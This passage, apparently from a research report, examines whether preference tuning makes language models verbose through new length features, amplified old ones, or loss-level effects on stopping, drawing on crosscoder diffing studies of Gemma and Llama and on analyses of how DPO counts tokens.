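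Toxicity may also be an imperfect precedent for length, because a model can avoid an insult by steering clear of certain states and otherwise writing as usual, while a longer answer requires more content. The precedent still suggests a test. If DPO changes length as it changed toxicity, the base model's length direction should survive tuning almost unchanged, but with a higher average activation on the same text. Subtracting that increase from the tuned model's activations should then return its answers to roughly their length before tuning.

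## The case for a new feature: length latents that crosscoders find only in the chat model

The toxicity study started from a known direction and then compared the models. That kind of search can show that tuning reused an existing direction, but it can't find one that tuning created, because the base model has no such direction to start from. Finding new features requires a method that examines both models at once, with no property chosen in advance. The crosscoder is the best-known method of this kind, and one crosscoder study reports latents for requested length and detail that are prominent in a chat model and nearly absent from its base model.

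### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. They run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer, which gives two vectors for each token. An encoder combines the two vectors into a single list of numbers, one per latent, most of them zero. The number for latent $j$ is its activation, $f_j$, and the two models share it. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's vector from these activations:

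$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each latent has two output vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the $b$ terms are constants. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10, $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ has length 1, and $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has length 0.2. The latent then adds a vector of length 10 to the chat model's reconstruction and one of length 2 to the base model's.

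Training reduces the reconstruction error for both models, plus a penalty that keeps most latents inactive on any given token:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

This is an L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It charges separately for the two output vectors. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, training can remove half the charge by shrinking the base vector to nothing, so the two lengths should reveal which model uses the latent. Researchers summarise them in a relative norm:

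$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

A value of 0 means only the base model uses the latent, 1 means only the chat model does, and 0.5 means the vectors are equally long. By the usual cut-offs, latents below 0.1 are base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 are shared, and those above 0.9 are chat-only.

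A crosscoder gives each latent one activation shared by both models, so amplification in the chat model appears as a longer chat vector. Doubling the strength of a direction the base model already has gives a relative norm of 0.75, and multiplying it by five gives 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector, so it could be an old direction that tuning greatly strengthened.

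Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with between four and five thousand latents in each model-specific group. They took the model-specific latents as signs of "features learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". The case for a new feature relies on this reading, but they warned that they could not readily interpret most of these latents. In almost all the shared latents, the two output vectors, one for each model, pointed the same way. In a few thousand, the vectors were unrelated or opposed, and they suspected that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

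### Length latents in Gemma 2 2B

The evidence on length comes from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which compares Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on activations from layer 13 of 26, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat conversations. To interpret a latent, they read texts that activated it at various strengths, guessed what it represented, and wrote new prompts to test the guess.

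Latent 4622 responds to requests for detail. On four requests for an apple cake recipe that differed almost only in the detail or length requested, its activation was 82.2 for a "detailed" recipe, 80.6 for a "lengthy" one, 19.9 for a "super short" one and 0 for a recipe in one sentence. The latent is not just detecting one word, since "detailed" and "lengthy" gave nearly the same activation.

The paper describes latent 69447 as a measure of requested response length. Its activation was highest on a request for a paragraph, which is odd for a latent that tracks length, unless no test prompt asked for anything longer. It may instead respond to requests for one particular length, while other latents respond to requests for essays or one-word replies. A third latent, 10925, activates when the user wants a summary. Its activation reached 100.6 on an instruction to summarise a passage and 16.7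 on an instruction to critique the same passage.

All three latents have relative norms above 0.9. The simple interpretation is that tuning gave Gemma features for how much the user wants to read, and that the base model had none of them.

### How an old concept can look new

Minder and colleagues found the three latents with a modified crosscoder. They had first trained a crosscoder with the original L1 penalty and found 3,176 chat-only latents, many of them hard to interpret. They identified two ways the penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it.

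They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 4 in the chat model and 1 in the base model whenever its latent is active, and that the activation is always 1 and $\lambda$ is 2. For each model, training minimises $(s - b)^2 + 2b$, where $s$ is the concept's true strength and $b$ is the learned length. The best length is $s - 1$, which is 3 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is therefore 1, even though the base model has the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. Without the penalty it would be 0.875, below the chat-only cut-off.

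The other is latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept equally strongly and in the same direction, a crosscoder can use either one shared latent for it or a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that activate together. With an activation of 5 and output vectors of length 1, the shared latent adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the sparsity penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$. The separate latents add 5 each, for the same total. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss is the same either way, and the concept may well end up as a chat-only latent paired with a base-only one.

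To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. They take a latent's chat vector and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

They fit $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model's activations in the same way and divide the base value by the chat value. The ratio, $\nu_j$, is near 0 if the base model lacks the concept on the inputs where the latent is active, and near 1 if the base model has it as strongly as the chat model does. In the shrinkage example, the chat vector has a length of 3, so the fitted multiples are 1/3 for the base model and 4/3 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.25, which matches the true relative strength.

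Fitting the reconstructed and unreconstructed parts of the base activation separately shows whether shrinkage or decoupling occurred. Shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly specific to the chat model if its ratio is below 0.2 for the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

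They address this by training a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on the lengths of the output vectors. It ranks latents by their contribution across a batch of text, keeps a fixed number of the largest, about 100 per token here, and sets the rest to zero. Without the length penalty, the loss no longer favors shrinking a base vector that improves the reconstruction. Training now also discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because they would take up two of the limited places where a shared latent would take up one.

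The table gives the number of chat-only latents under each method for three pairs of base and chat models. A latent counts as false if its scaling ratio exceeds 0.6, which means the base model has most of what the latent represents.

| Base and chat pair | Chat-only, L1 penalty | False | Chat-only, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
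| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |

The Gemma crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents and 62,373 shared ones, so the base and chat models still share the great majority of the dictionary after tuning. Minder and colleagues describe individual latents only from Gemma, and it is unclear whether the Llama chat models have length latents too.

The length latents easily pass the stricter test, so neither looks like a product of the L1 penalty. For latent 69447, the ratio is −0.02 in the unreconstructed part and 0.26 in the reconstruction. For latent 4622, it is −0.01 and 0.08. If tuning had only amplified old directions on the same inputs, it would have had to strengthen them roughly fourfold and twelvefold. That is possible, but it is much more than the doubling in the earlier worked example, and some of the remaining signal in the base model probably comes from other concepts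 whose directions overlap with these.

The small total is only weak evidence against new features, because crosscoders are biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, while a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0 reduces the total by only 1.0, so training favours the shared one when the dictionary has room for just one of them. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reproduced this competition with artificial data in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. When the dictionary was too small for all the true features, the exclusive latents that the crosscoder still learned were active unusually often. A real dictionary is probably always too small, so a new feature that affected length on only a few kinds of prompt could easily fail to get its own latent.

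Minder and colleagues tried letting each model select its active latents independently. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more latents that passed the scaling test. The counts also depend on the cut-off. Without a relative-norm criterion, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 latents with both scaling ratios below 0.2, and the L1 crosscoder has 13.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents carry

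A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on the model's output. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid by feeding the base model's layer 13 activations into the chat model's remaining layers. They ran it on 512 conversations with answers the chat model had written, and measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's. Then they added the chat vectors of chosen latents to the base activations and measured how much the divergence fell.

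Swapping in the chat version of every latent, including the shared ones, reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. Both figures exclude the first token of each answer. They measure how well the whole dictionary captures the difference between the models, so they are weak evidence about the chat-only latents alone.

A narrower test used the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the bottom half by 6%. So the latents most specific to the chat model account for much of the difference at the start of an answer. But the top half contains 1,588 latents, while only 134 count as chat-only, and Minder and colleagues did not test the length latents separately.

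The results are weaker for whole answers, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the dictionary did. Minder and colleagues conclude that their crosscoders capture how an answer begins but work less well on longer text. This limits their use for studying verbosity, because the decision to add another section usually comes hundreds of tokens in. The limitation matters less if the model sets a length before it starts writing, which the probe results make fairly plausible.

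The KL divergence is also a poor measure of what controls length. In the earlier example, halving the chance of stopping at each token doubled the average answer but produced a divergence of only about 0.001 per token. In one of Minder and colleagues' better hybrids, the remaining divergence over whole answers was 0.239. A latent that doubled the length of every answer could therefore look almost useless by this measure, while one that made the model open with "Okay" could look important. The experiment is not evidence for or against the idea that latents 4622 and 69447 make answers longer.

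Steering would be a more direct test. Minder and colleagues steered two of Gemma's refusal latents on the question "How do I make cheese?". One made the model claim that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and the other made it object to harmful stereotypes, though it still answered both times. They report no such experiment for the length latents. One could add latent 4622's vector to the model's activations on a plain request for a recipe and count the tokens in the answer.

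### Answering a request for length

Latents 4622 and 69447 could be new in the chat model and still have nothing to do with verbosity. They respond to what the user asked for, whereas preference tuning lengthens answers when nobody has asked for a long one. Any model that follows instructions about length needs something like them, whether its answers are usually terse or verbose.

All four recipe prompts specify a length or an amount of detail, so they don't show how strongly latent 4622 activates on a plain request for an apple cake recipe. Measuring this would take one more prompt. An activation of 5 would mean that the chat model treats the plain request much like a request for brevity. An activation of 70 would suggest that the model responds to an ordinary question as though the user had asked for detail, which would make the latent a serious candidate for a cause of verbosity.

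Latent 51823 in the L1 crosscoder is the closest thing to a latent for unrequested length. It is more active on broad, conceptual questions than on specific ones, whether or not the user mentions length, and it passes both scaling tests. But broad questions need longer answers, so a latent that activates on them and lengthens the reply would be responding to the content, and the extra length would not be verbosity as defined here.

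Where these latents activate also fits a role in following instructions. Chat models receive conversations in a format that uses special template tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. About 93% of latent 4622's activations fall on template tokens, as do 40% of latent 69447's. Of all 134 chat-only latents, 40% activate mainly on these tokens. Copying the chat model's activations into the hybrid at template tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, patching in the 1,588 most chat-specific latents. Much of what tuning added seems to be a summary of the request, held just before the reply begins.

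Such a summary at a template token would do little to help a base model predict text, because ordinary documents don't contain the chat template. The base model presumably still distinguishes "a detailed recipe" from "a one-sentence recipe" at those words, since the texts that follow them differ. Tuning may have taught the model to carry this information to the template token. A crosscoder that compares the two models at that token would then find it only in the chat model.

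Any training on example conversations could teach this. The Gemma chat model had gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison can't show which stage produced the latents. When Minder and colleagues compared two tuned models, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents exclusive to the later one.

### An old direction on new inputs

Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a novel latent (a new feature, in this report's terms) from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted (a changed trigger).

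This happens because both models share each latent's activation. In the earlier example, the base model activates a direction on encyclopedia articles, and the chat model also activates it on casual questions. No single latent can describe this, because a latent that is active on a casual question is active for both models. In an appendix, Minder and colleagues work out that an ideal crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the articles and a chat-only latent with the same direction for the casual questions. So even a crosscoder that works perfectly learns a chat-only latent when the only change is in what activates an existing direction.

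Latent scaling doesn't distinguish an existing direction from a new feature here, because it measures the base model only on inputs where the latent is active. The base model's direction is inactive on the casual questions, so the ratio is near 0, as it would be for a new feature.

This happens in practice, at least with the L1 penalty. Among Gemma's latents, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat vector and a base-only latent's base vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Decoupling would make both latents in a pair active on the same text, but in 60% of the pairs they were active mainly in different contexts. In those pairs, both models apparently represent the concept in the same way but use it in different places.

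Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately. They generated artificial activations for two models with the same features, and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once came out as exclusive latents, even though both models had them, and each model had a similar number of these latents. They had also seen similar numbers of exclusive latents for each model when comparing real base models with their tuned versions, and they suggest that subtle differences in when features are active may be part of the reason.

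The BatchTopK results for Gemma better support the case for new features. The crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents and only 5 base-only ones. If tuning had mostly moved old features from one kind of input to another, we would expect more base-only latents for the inputs those features had left. Minder and colleagues also compared the directions of chat-only latents with those of latents that the base model uses substantially (relative norm below 0.6) and found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. If tuning had simply extended a common base direction to new inputs, this search should have found the shared latent for the old inputs.

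This rules out the simplest form of reuse, but not others. An old direction that tuning had partly rotated, as in the earlier example, would not show up. The same is true of a direction so rare in the training text that the crosscoder never learned a shared latent for it, which is a real possibility if the base model activates it on one document in a million. I put more weight on the missing matches than on the chat-only label, but they can't establish that the base model had no length direction of this kind.

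Lindsey and colleagues had already pointed to a method that tests for reuse more directly. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone, applies it to both models on the same prompts, and looks for latents that are active only in the tuned model. Any such latent represents a concept the base model already had, because the dictionary was learned from that model. If a base model's latent for thorough explanations were active on casual questions only after tuning, that would be good evidence that tuning had changed what triggers it. The method has the opposite blind spot, since a dictionary learned from the base model has no entry for a feature that tuning created.

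### Whether newer crosscoders can separate the two

Two crosscoder designs from 2026 are better at finding differences between models. Neither study examines length or compares a base model with its chat version, but either design could in principle be used on the length latents.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, wanted to find the small changes left by narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model on one false fact. They reserve 80% of the latents for differences between the models and add a term to the loss that makes those latents predict the difference in activations:

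$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert \left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}\right) - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{reserved}} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{original}}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

Each model wrote answers to general prompts, and both models process these answers as part of the training text. This gives the crosscoder more examples of text where the two models differ.

The method recovered a latent that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models tested, while ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in at most half of them. An ordinary crosscoder, like the one used on Gemma, could therefore miss a small change that matters. As a check, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every reserved latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method does not appear to produce false differences.

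The two models still share each latent's activation, so the crosscoder alone can't distinguish a new direction from an old one that has become active on new inputs. Kassem and colleagues use a steering test to help with this. They add the direction found by the crosscoder to the original model. When the direction came from a model that had learned to give harmful advice, the original model gave harmful advice too. They conclude that the capability was already present but normally inactive.

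That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. In another experiment, fine-tuning had taught a model the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected the claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added the direction. The original model probably had no dormant feature for this invented advice. More likely, its later layers could process a vector built from concepts the model already represented, such as baking and high heat. Steering shows that the original model can respond to a direction, but not whether it ever activates that direction without steering.

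The test can still give partial answers. Steering the original model with the direction from a model trained to prefer cats produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The original model's later layers evidently responded to something in the direction, but not to the specific preference for cats. If adding latent 4622's chat vector to the Gemma base model made its continuations longer and more detailed, at least the later layers' response to that vector would predate tuning. If it had no effect, the case for a new feature would be considerably stronger.

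Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which assigns some latents to one model, some to the other, and the rest to both. If a latent belongs to only one model, the design fixes its output vector for the other model at zero. This removes the competition with shared latents that makes exclusive ones hard to find. On artificial data with 102 truly exclusive concepts, the design recovered more of them than ordinary crosscoders did, but it usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts that it had labelled as exclusive.

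That tradeoff is reasonable for an auditor who wants a list of possible differences. But it makes it harder to tell whether a length feature is new, because a zero vector that the designer imposed is not evidence that the base model lacks the concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken provide a separate check. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to transfer a latent's direction, and steer both models. A language model then rates how similar the effects are. If the second model responds differently, the latent is probably exclusive to the first. They used this check on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures, but it would also work on a base and chat pair. Like the steering test in *Delta-Crosscoder*, it measures how later layers respond to the direction, not whether any inputs already activate it in the base model.

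Closing the gap would require a crosscoder that lets a latent have a different activation in each model but keeps its two output vectors tied. Researchers could then check whether a length latent ever activates in the base model, and on which inputs.

### Where amplification would appear

Even if latents 4622 and 69447 are new, tuning could also have strengthened older length directions. These would appear in a part of the dictionary that Minder and colleagues say they left relatively unexplored. A direction that tuning strengthened by a factor of 1.25 to 5 has a relative norm between 0.6 and 0.9, so it is classed as neither shared nor chat-only. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, up to about 11,200 latents fall outside the three named groups, and some of them may be length latents. Because the study looked for latents that tuning might have created, it can't show that creation mattered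 more than amplification.

Minder and colleagues note that the chat model's activations are larger overall, which shifts the whole distribution of relative norms upward. A length latent at 0.65 would suggest that tuning amplified length in particular, but only if most other latents were clearly lower.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) classifies shared latents as preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected, based on the relative lengths of each latent's output vectors and the angle between them. It applies six methods, including PPO and DPO, to three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the changes it finds come from preference tuning. DPO tended to rotate shared latents in the Llama and Qwen models, while PPO mostly preserved their existing arrangement. A method's effects also varied between model families.

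They did not look for length latents, and their crosscoders use only the final token of the prompt, so they miss anything that happens while the model generates its answer. But if the pattern holds for length, PPO and DPO could produce equally long answers through different internal changes, and a result from one model family might not apply to another.

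## The case that no single verbosity feature exists

Researchers looking for a verbosity direction assume that one exists. On the third view, preference tuning lengthens answers because of how the loss adds up tokens, how readily the model stops, and how much content it includes. None of these obviously requires part of the network to represent verbosity. Nobody appears to have tested this view on the internals of a preference-tuned model, so the evidence for it comes from the mathematics of the loss and studies of model outputs.

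### How DPO counts tokens

The DPO loss contains an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the increase in an answer's log-probability since training began. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write this reward as a sum over the answer's $T$ tokens. Leaving out a term that is the same for both answers to a prompt, it is

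$$r(x, y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If training makes every token in a 200-token answer and a 400-token answer to the same prompt about 1% more likely, each logarithm is 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the short answer's reward is 0.1 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.2, and the long answer's is 0.4, only because it has more tokens. This difference of 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.60 if the long answer is the preferred one, and raises it to 0.80 if the short one is.

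In a dataset where long and short answers win equally often, these effects would largely cancel out. Lu and colleagues present the token count as a cause of verbosity in addition to biased data, but in this example it magnifies an imbalance already in the data.

Training can also raise the probability of the preferred answer while lowering that of the rejected one. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens and the other has 40, and training raises the log-probability of each preferred token by 0.01 and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount. The preferred answer then leads by 0.6 whichever answer is longer, and the longer answer contributes two-thirds of that lead. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this still favours length. The model learns to write the long answer when it is preferred and to avoid it when it is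 rejected, but the probability a rejected long answer loses need not go to the short one.

Their formal derivation is less convincing. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. But this difference comes mostly from the choice of variable. If we differentiate with respect to log-probabilities instead, the two derivatives have the same size, and length matters only through the number of token log-probabilities summed for each answer.

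Standard DPO scores an answer only by how much its log-probability has changed since training began, so it doesn't penalise long answers for starting with lower log-probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, draws the opposite conclusion, that DPO implicitly penalises verbosity because long answers have lower log-probabilities.

Both 2024 papers proposed corrections. Lu and colleagues randomly sample tokens from the longer answer so that both answers contribute the same number, 200 in the example. Liu and colleagues keep every token but multiply the log-probabilities of those beyond the shorter answer's length by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the 400-token answer counts as 300 tokens. Their models gave answers 10% to 40% shorter than those of models trained with ordinary DPO.

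Some other methods average the log-probability over the tokens and drop the frozen copy. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging creates a different shortcut. Models tend to be less uncertain per token in longer texts, so a model can lower the score of a rejected answer by shortening it, without learning what was wrong with it. To counter this, they penalize the probability of the end token, and the penalty grows the further the answer falls short of a target length. Developers can use this method to make answers longer or shorter without identifying any feature inside the model.

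The choice of loss affects answer length. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* compares twelve preference-tuning methods applied to the same instruction-tuned model. After tuning, average answer length ranged from 516 to 1,588 tokens, and only two of the methods made the model's answers longer.

But DPO's token count can't fully explain why answers get longer, because they also get longer under PPO, where the reward model gives each answer a single score. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), DPO added 110 tokens to the instruction-tuned model's average answer and PPO added 75.

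### Why DPO can discourage stopping

If a model has a constant chance of stopping at each token, as in the earlier example, lowering the end token's logit by the same amount everywhere makes every kind of answer longer. The model doesn't need to represent length for this to happen.

DPO can reward this change directly. The probability of an ordinary token is the probability that the model does not stop, multiplied by the probability that it then chooses that token over the others. Suppose tuning changes only the chance of stopping, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. Each ordinary token's log-probability then rises by about 0.0025, which adds about 1.0 to the 400-token answer's total and 0.5 to the 200-token answer's. The end token's log-probability falls by 0.69 in both, so this drop cancels when DPO subtracts one total from the other. The longer answer gains about 0.5 relative to the shorter one,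 or 0.05 after multiplying by $\beta$.

If longer answers win on balance, DPO can reduce its loss by making stopping less likely, and only the pairs where the shorter answer won push the other way. Supervised training, by contrast, penalizes the model for giving the end token a low probability wherever an example ends. This difference may partly explain why Park and colleagues' DPO models wrote longer answers than those in their data. The reduction in loss is small, though, and real tuning changes much else at the same time.

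### What a change in the stopping rate predicts

Changing only when a model stops should leave the start of its answer intact. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) proves that if a decoding rule raises only the scores of the stop tokens, and the model always picks its most likely token, the new answer is an exact opening portion of the old one, followed by a stop token. By the same reasoning, lowering the stop scores should reproduce the old answer word for word and then add to it.

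Most preference tuning probably changes more than the point at which a model stops writing, and this is easy to check. Singhal and colleagues suspected that their PPO models lengthened answers with more descriptive writing, which would change the text well before its original end. Tuning that makes a model organise its answer under headings from the first line also changes more than the stopping point.

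A uniform change should also lengthen answers to every kind of prompt, but results from Tsymboi and colleagues contradict this. They trained an instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with two different reward models and measured its answers on two benchmarks.

| Model | Public benchmark, mean tokens | Company's own requests, mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 1,332 | 259 |
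| After reinforcement learning, general reward model | 1,261 | 286 |
| After reinforcement learning, reward model adapted to company data | 1,261 | 362 |

Both versions' responses became 5% shorter on the public benchmark. On the company's requests, they became 10% longer with the general reward model and 40% longer with the adapted one. No single shift in the end token's logit can shorten responses to one set of prompts and lengthen responses to another. Tsymboi and colleagues suspect that the adapted reward model had learned superficial stylistic preferences from the company's data.

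A stopping rate that varies with the situation could still fit these figures if it were lower after a short answer and higher after a long one. But the model would then need an internal signal for which situation it was in, and that signal could be the kind of feature that, on this view, doesn't exist.

A simple stopping rule can nevertheless improve a base model's answers considerably. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the Llama-2-7B base model with three handwritten rules. The first, the stopping rule, steadily raises the end token's score as the answer grows. The second adjusts the scores of 15 words by fixed amounts, and the third penalises repetition. With all three, the model's answers beat those of an instruction-tuned version 24.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model alone. Removing the stopping rule lowered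 the figure to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other rules caused.

The rules don't depend on the question, so the base model must already have most of what it needs to give a passable answer. The experiment is about instruction following, and its stopping rule shortens answers. It shows that a crude change to stopping can produce behaviour that seems to require learning, but it doesn't show that preference tuning makes such a change.

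### Measuring the end token before and after tuning

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, measured the end token's probability before and after DPO while training models to talk with autistic children without endorsing the children's mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Chinese therapy dialogues, then applied DPO to 912 pairs of answers. When given the same reference reply, the DPO model was substantially less likely than the fine-tuned model to stop where the reply ended.

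The model's answers grew from an average of 9.5 tokens to 17.8. The preferred answers in the training pairs were longer than the rejected ones, at 16.3 characters against 12.8, so the direction of the change fits the calculation above.

However, much of the added text may come from malfunction. The share of repeated four-word sequences rose from about 1% to 4%, and the share of answers with at least 30 tokens rose from 2% to 10%. If those additional long answers each ran about 100 tokens longer than before, they would account for the entire increase in the average, even if the typical answer had not changed. Lai and colleagues interpret the lower stopping probability as a sign of this kind of collapse, which differs from a tendency to give detail.

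Their own method, TD-DPO, keeps the stopping probability close to its earlier level. In the rejected answer, it doubles the weight of tokens that differ from the preferred answer and halves the weight of tokens the two share. They also tried the same weighting on the preferred answer alone and on both answers.

| Where the weights apply | Mean answer, tokens |
|---|---|
| Rejected answer only | 7.8 |
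| Both answers | 11.0 |
| Preferred answer only | 17.2 |

Lai and colleagues attribute their method's success to smaller changes in the shared tokens. If the end token counts as shared, the cancellation described earlier suggests another explanation. Halving the end token's weight only in the rejected answer stops its contributions to the loss from cancelling, so the loss rises when the model becomes less likely to stop. Halving it only in the preferred answer has the opposite effect. The order of the results fits this explanation, but the weights must have other effects too. The end token cancels both in ordinary DPO and in the version that weights both answers, yet ordinary DPO produced much longer answers than that version.

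To repeat the measurement with a base model and compare the results, researchers have to add together the probabilities of all the stop tokens. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that base and tuned versions of Qwen3, Llama and Gemma often stop with different tokens. The Qwen3 base model mostly uses an end-of-document token, while the tuned model more often uses an end-of-turn token. Where answers end, the base model gave the end-of-turn token a probability of about $10^{-11}$. A researcher who tracked only one of these tokens would see an enormous change in stopping, even if the model had only switched from one token to the other.

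Their experiments also show what happens when stopping fails during on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and a larger tuned model scores each token. When the small model stopped with its own end token, the larger model gave that token a low score because it assigned more probability to a different end token. In Qwen3, the probability of the small model's usual end token fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero, and its answers grew towards the 7,168-token limit. Many answers reached the correct solution early and then became repetitive. Treating the different end tokens as one action fixed most of the problem.

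So training can lengthen answers greatly by suppressing one token. But this result came from distillation, not preference tuning, and the resulting text was mostly repetition. No one yet appears to have measured total stopping probability before and after ordinary preference tuning on answers of a few hundred tokens, the length at which people usually complain about verbosity.

### What the extra text contains

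Even a model with a normal tendency to stop will write more if it decides to include more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tuning makes four habits more common:

| Habit | Length when it occurs | How often, before and after | Average tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | 20 tokens | 10%, then 60% | 10 |
| Adding a caveat | 30 tokens | 30%, then 70% | 12 |
| Closing with a summary | 40 tokens | 20%, then 60% | 16 |
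| Giving a second example | 80 tokens | 10%, then 50% | 32 |

The average answer grows by 70 tokens, and no single habit explains even half of the increase. If an experimenter found and removed the direction that makes the model add a second example, the average answer would shrink by 32 tokens. The experimenter might reasonably call this a verbosity direction, though it has nothing to do with the other 38 tokens of the increase.

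*Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (Han, 2026) comes closest to testing whether over-long answers have one cause. Han trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same tasks with supervised examples. One learned to answer in proportion to the question, another to avoid saying too little, and the third to give the minimum sufficient answer. When the user added no further instructions to the request, the version trained to avoid saying too little averaged 40 Chinese characters per answer, compared with 22 for the proportionate one.

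Han then found that training on the correct end token shortened the answers, but training on the whole closing passage shortened them more, so the end token was only part of the cause. Asking the wordy model to say the same thing in fewer words often failed, while asking it to cut content worked better. In an English replication with another small model, asking it to reword reduced the average length from 337 characters to 252, and asking it to cut content reduced it to 118.

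Late stopping also mattered. Han gave 7-billion-parameter versions of the models an answer that was already sufficient and let them continue. The wordy model stopped immediately in 3 out of 100 cases, compared with 49 out of 100 for the proportionate model.

In a set of 80 annotated answers, the more common of the two faults depended on the user's instruction. When the model was told to stay within the request, including too much before the answer was complete was slightly more common than carrying on afterwards (17.5% against 12.5%). When it was told not to add unrequested help, carrying on was far more common (35% against 2.5%). Han concludes that the results "point away from a single length knob".

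These are small models trained on supervised examples. The examples for the wordy version were longer than the others, so that version may partly have learned their length. Han also measured only behaviour and leaves open how the models implement it internally. A single internal direction could both add content to an answer and keep the answer going afterwards.

### Format and completeness

There is some evidence that at least one ingredient of long answers, formatting, has its own representations in reward models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models' preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and ran them through reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, they looked for latents that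 were consistently more active on the formatted version.

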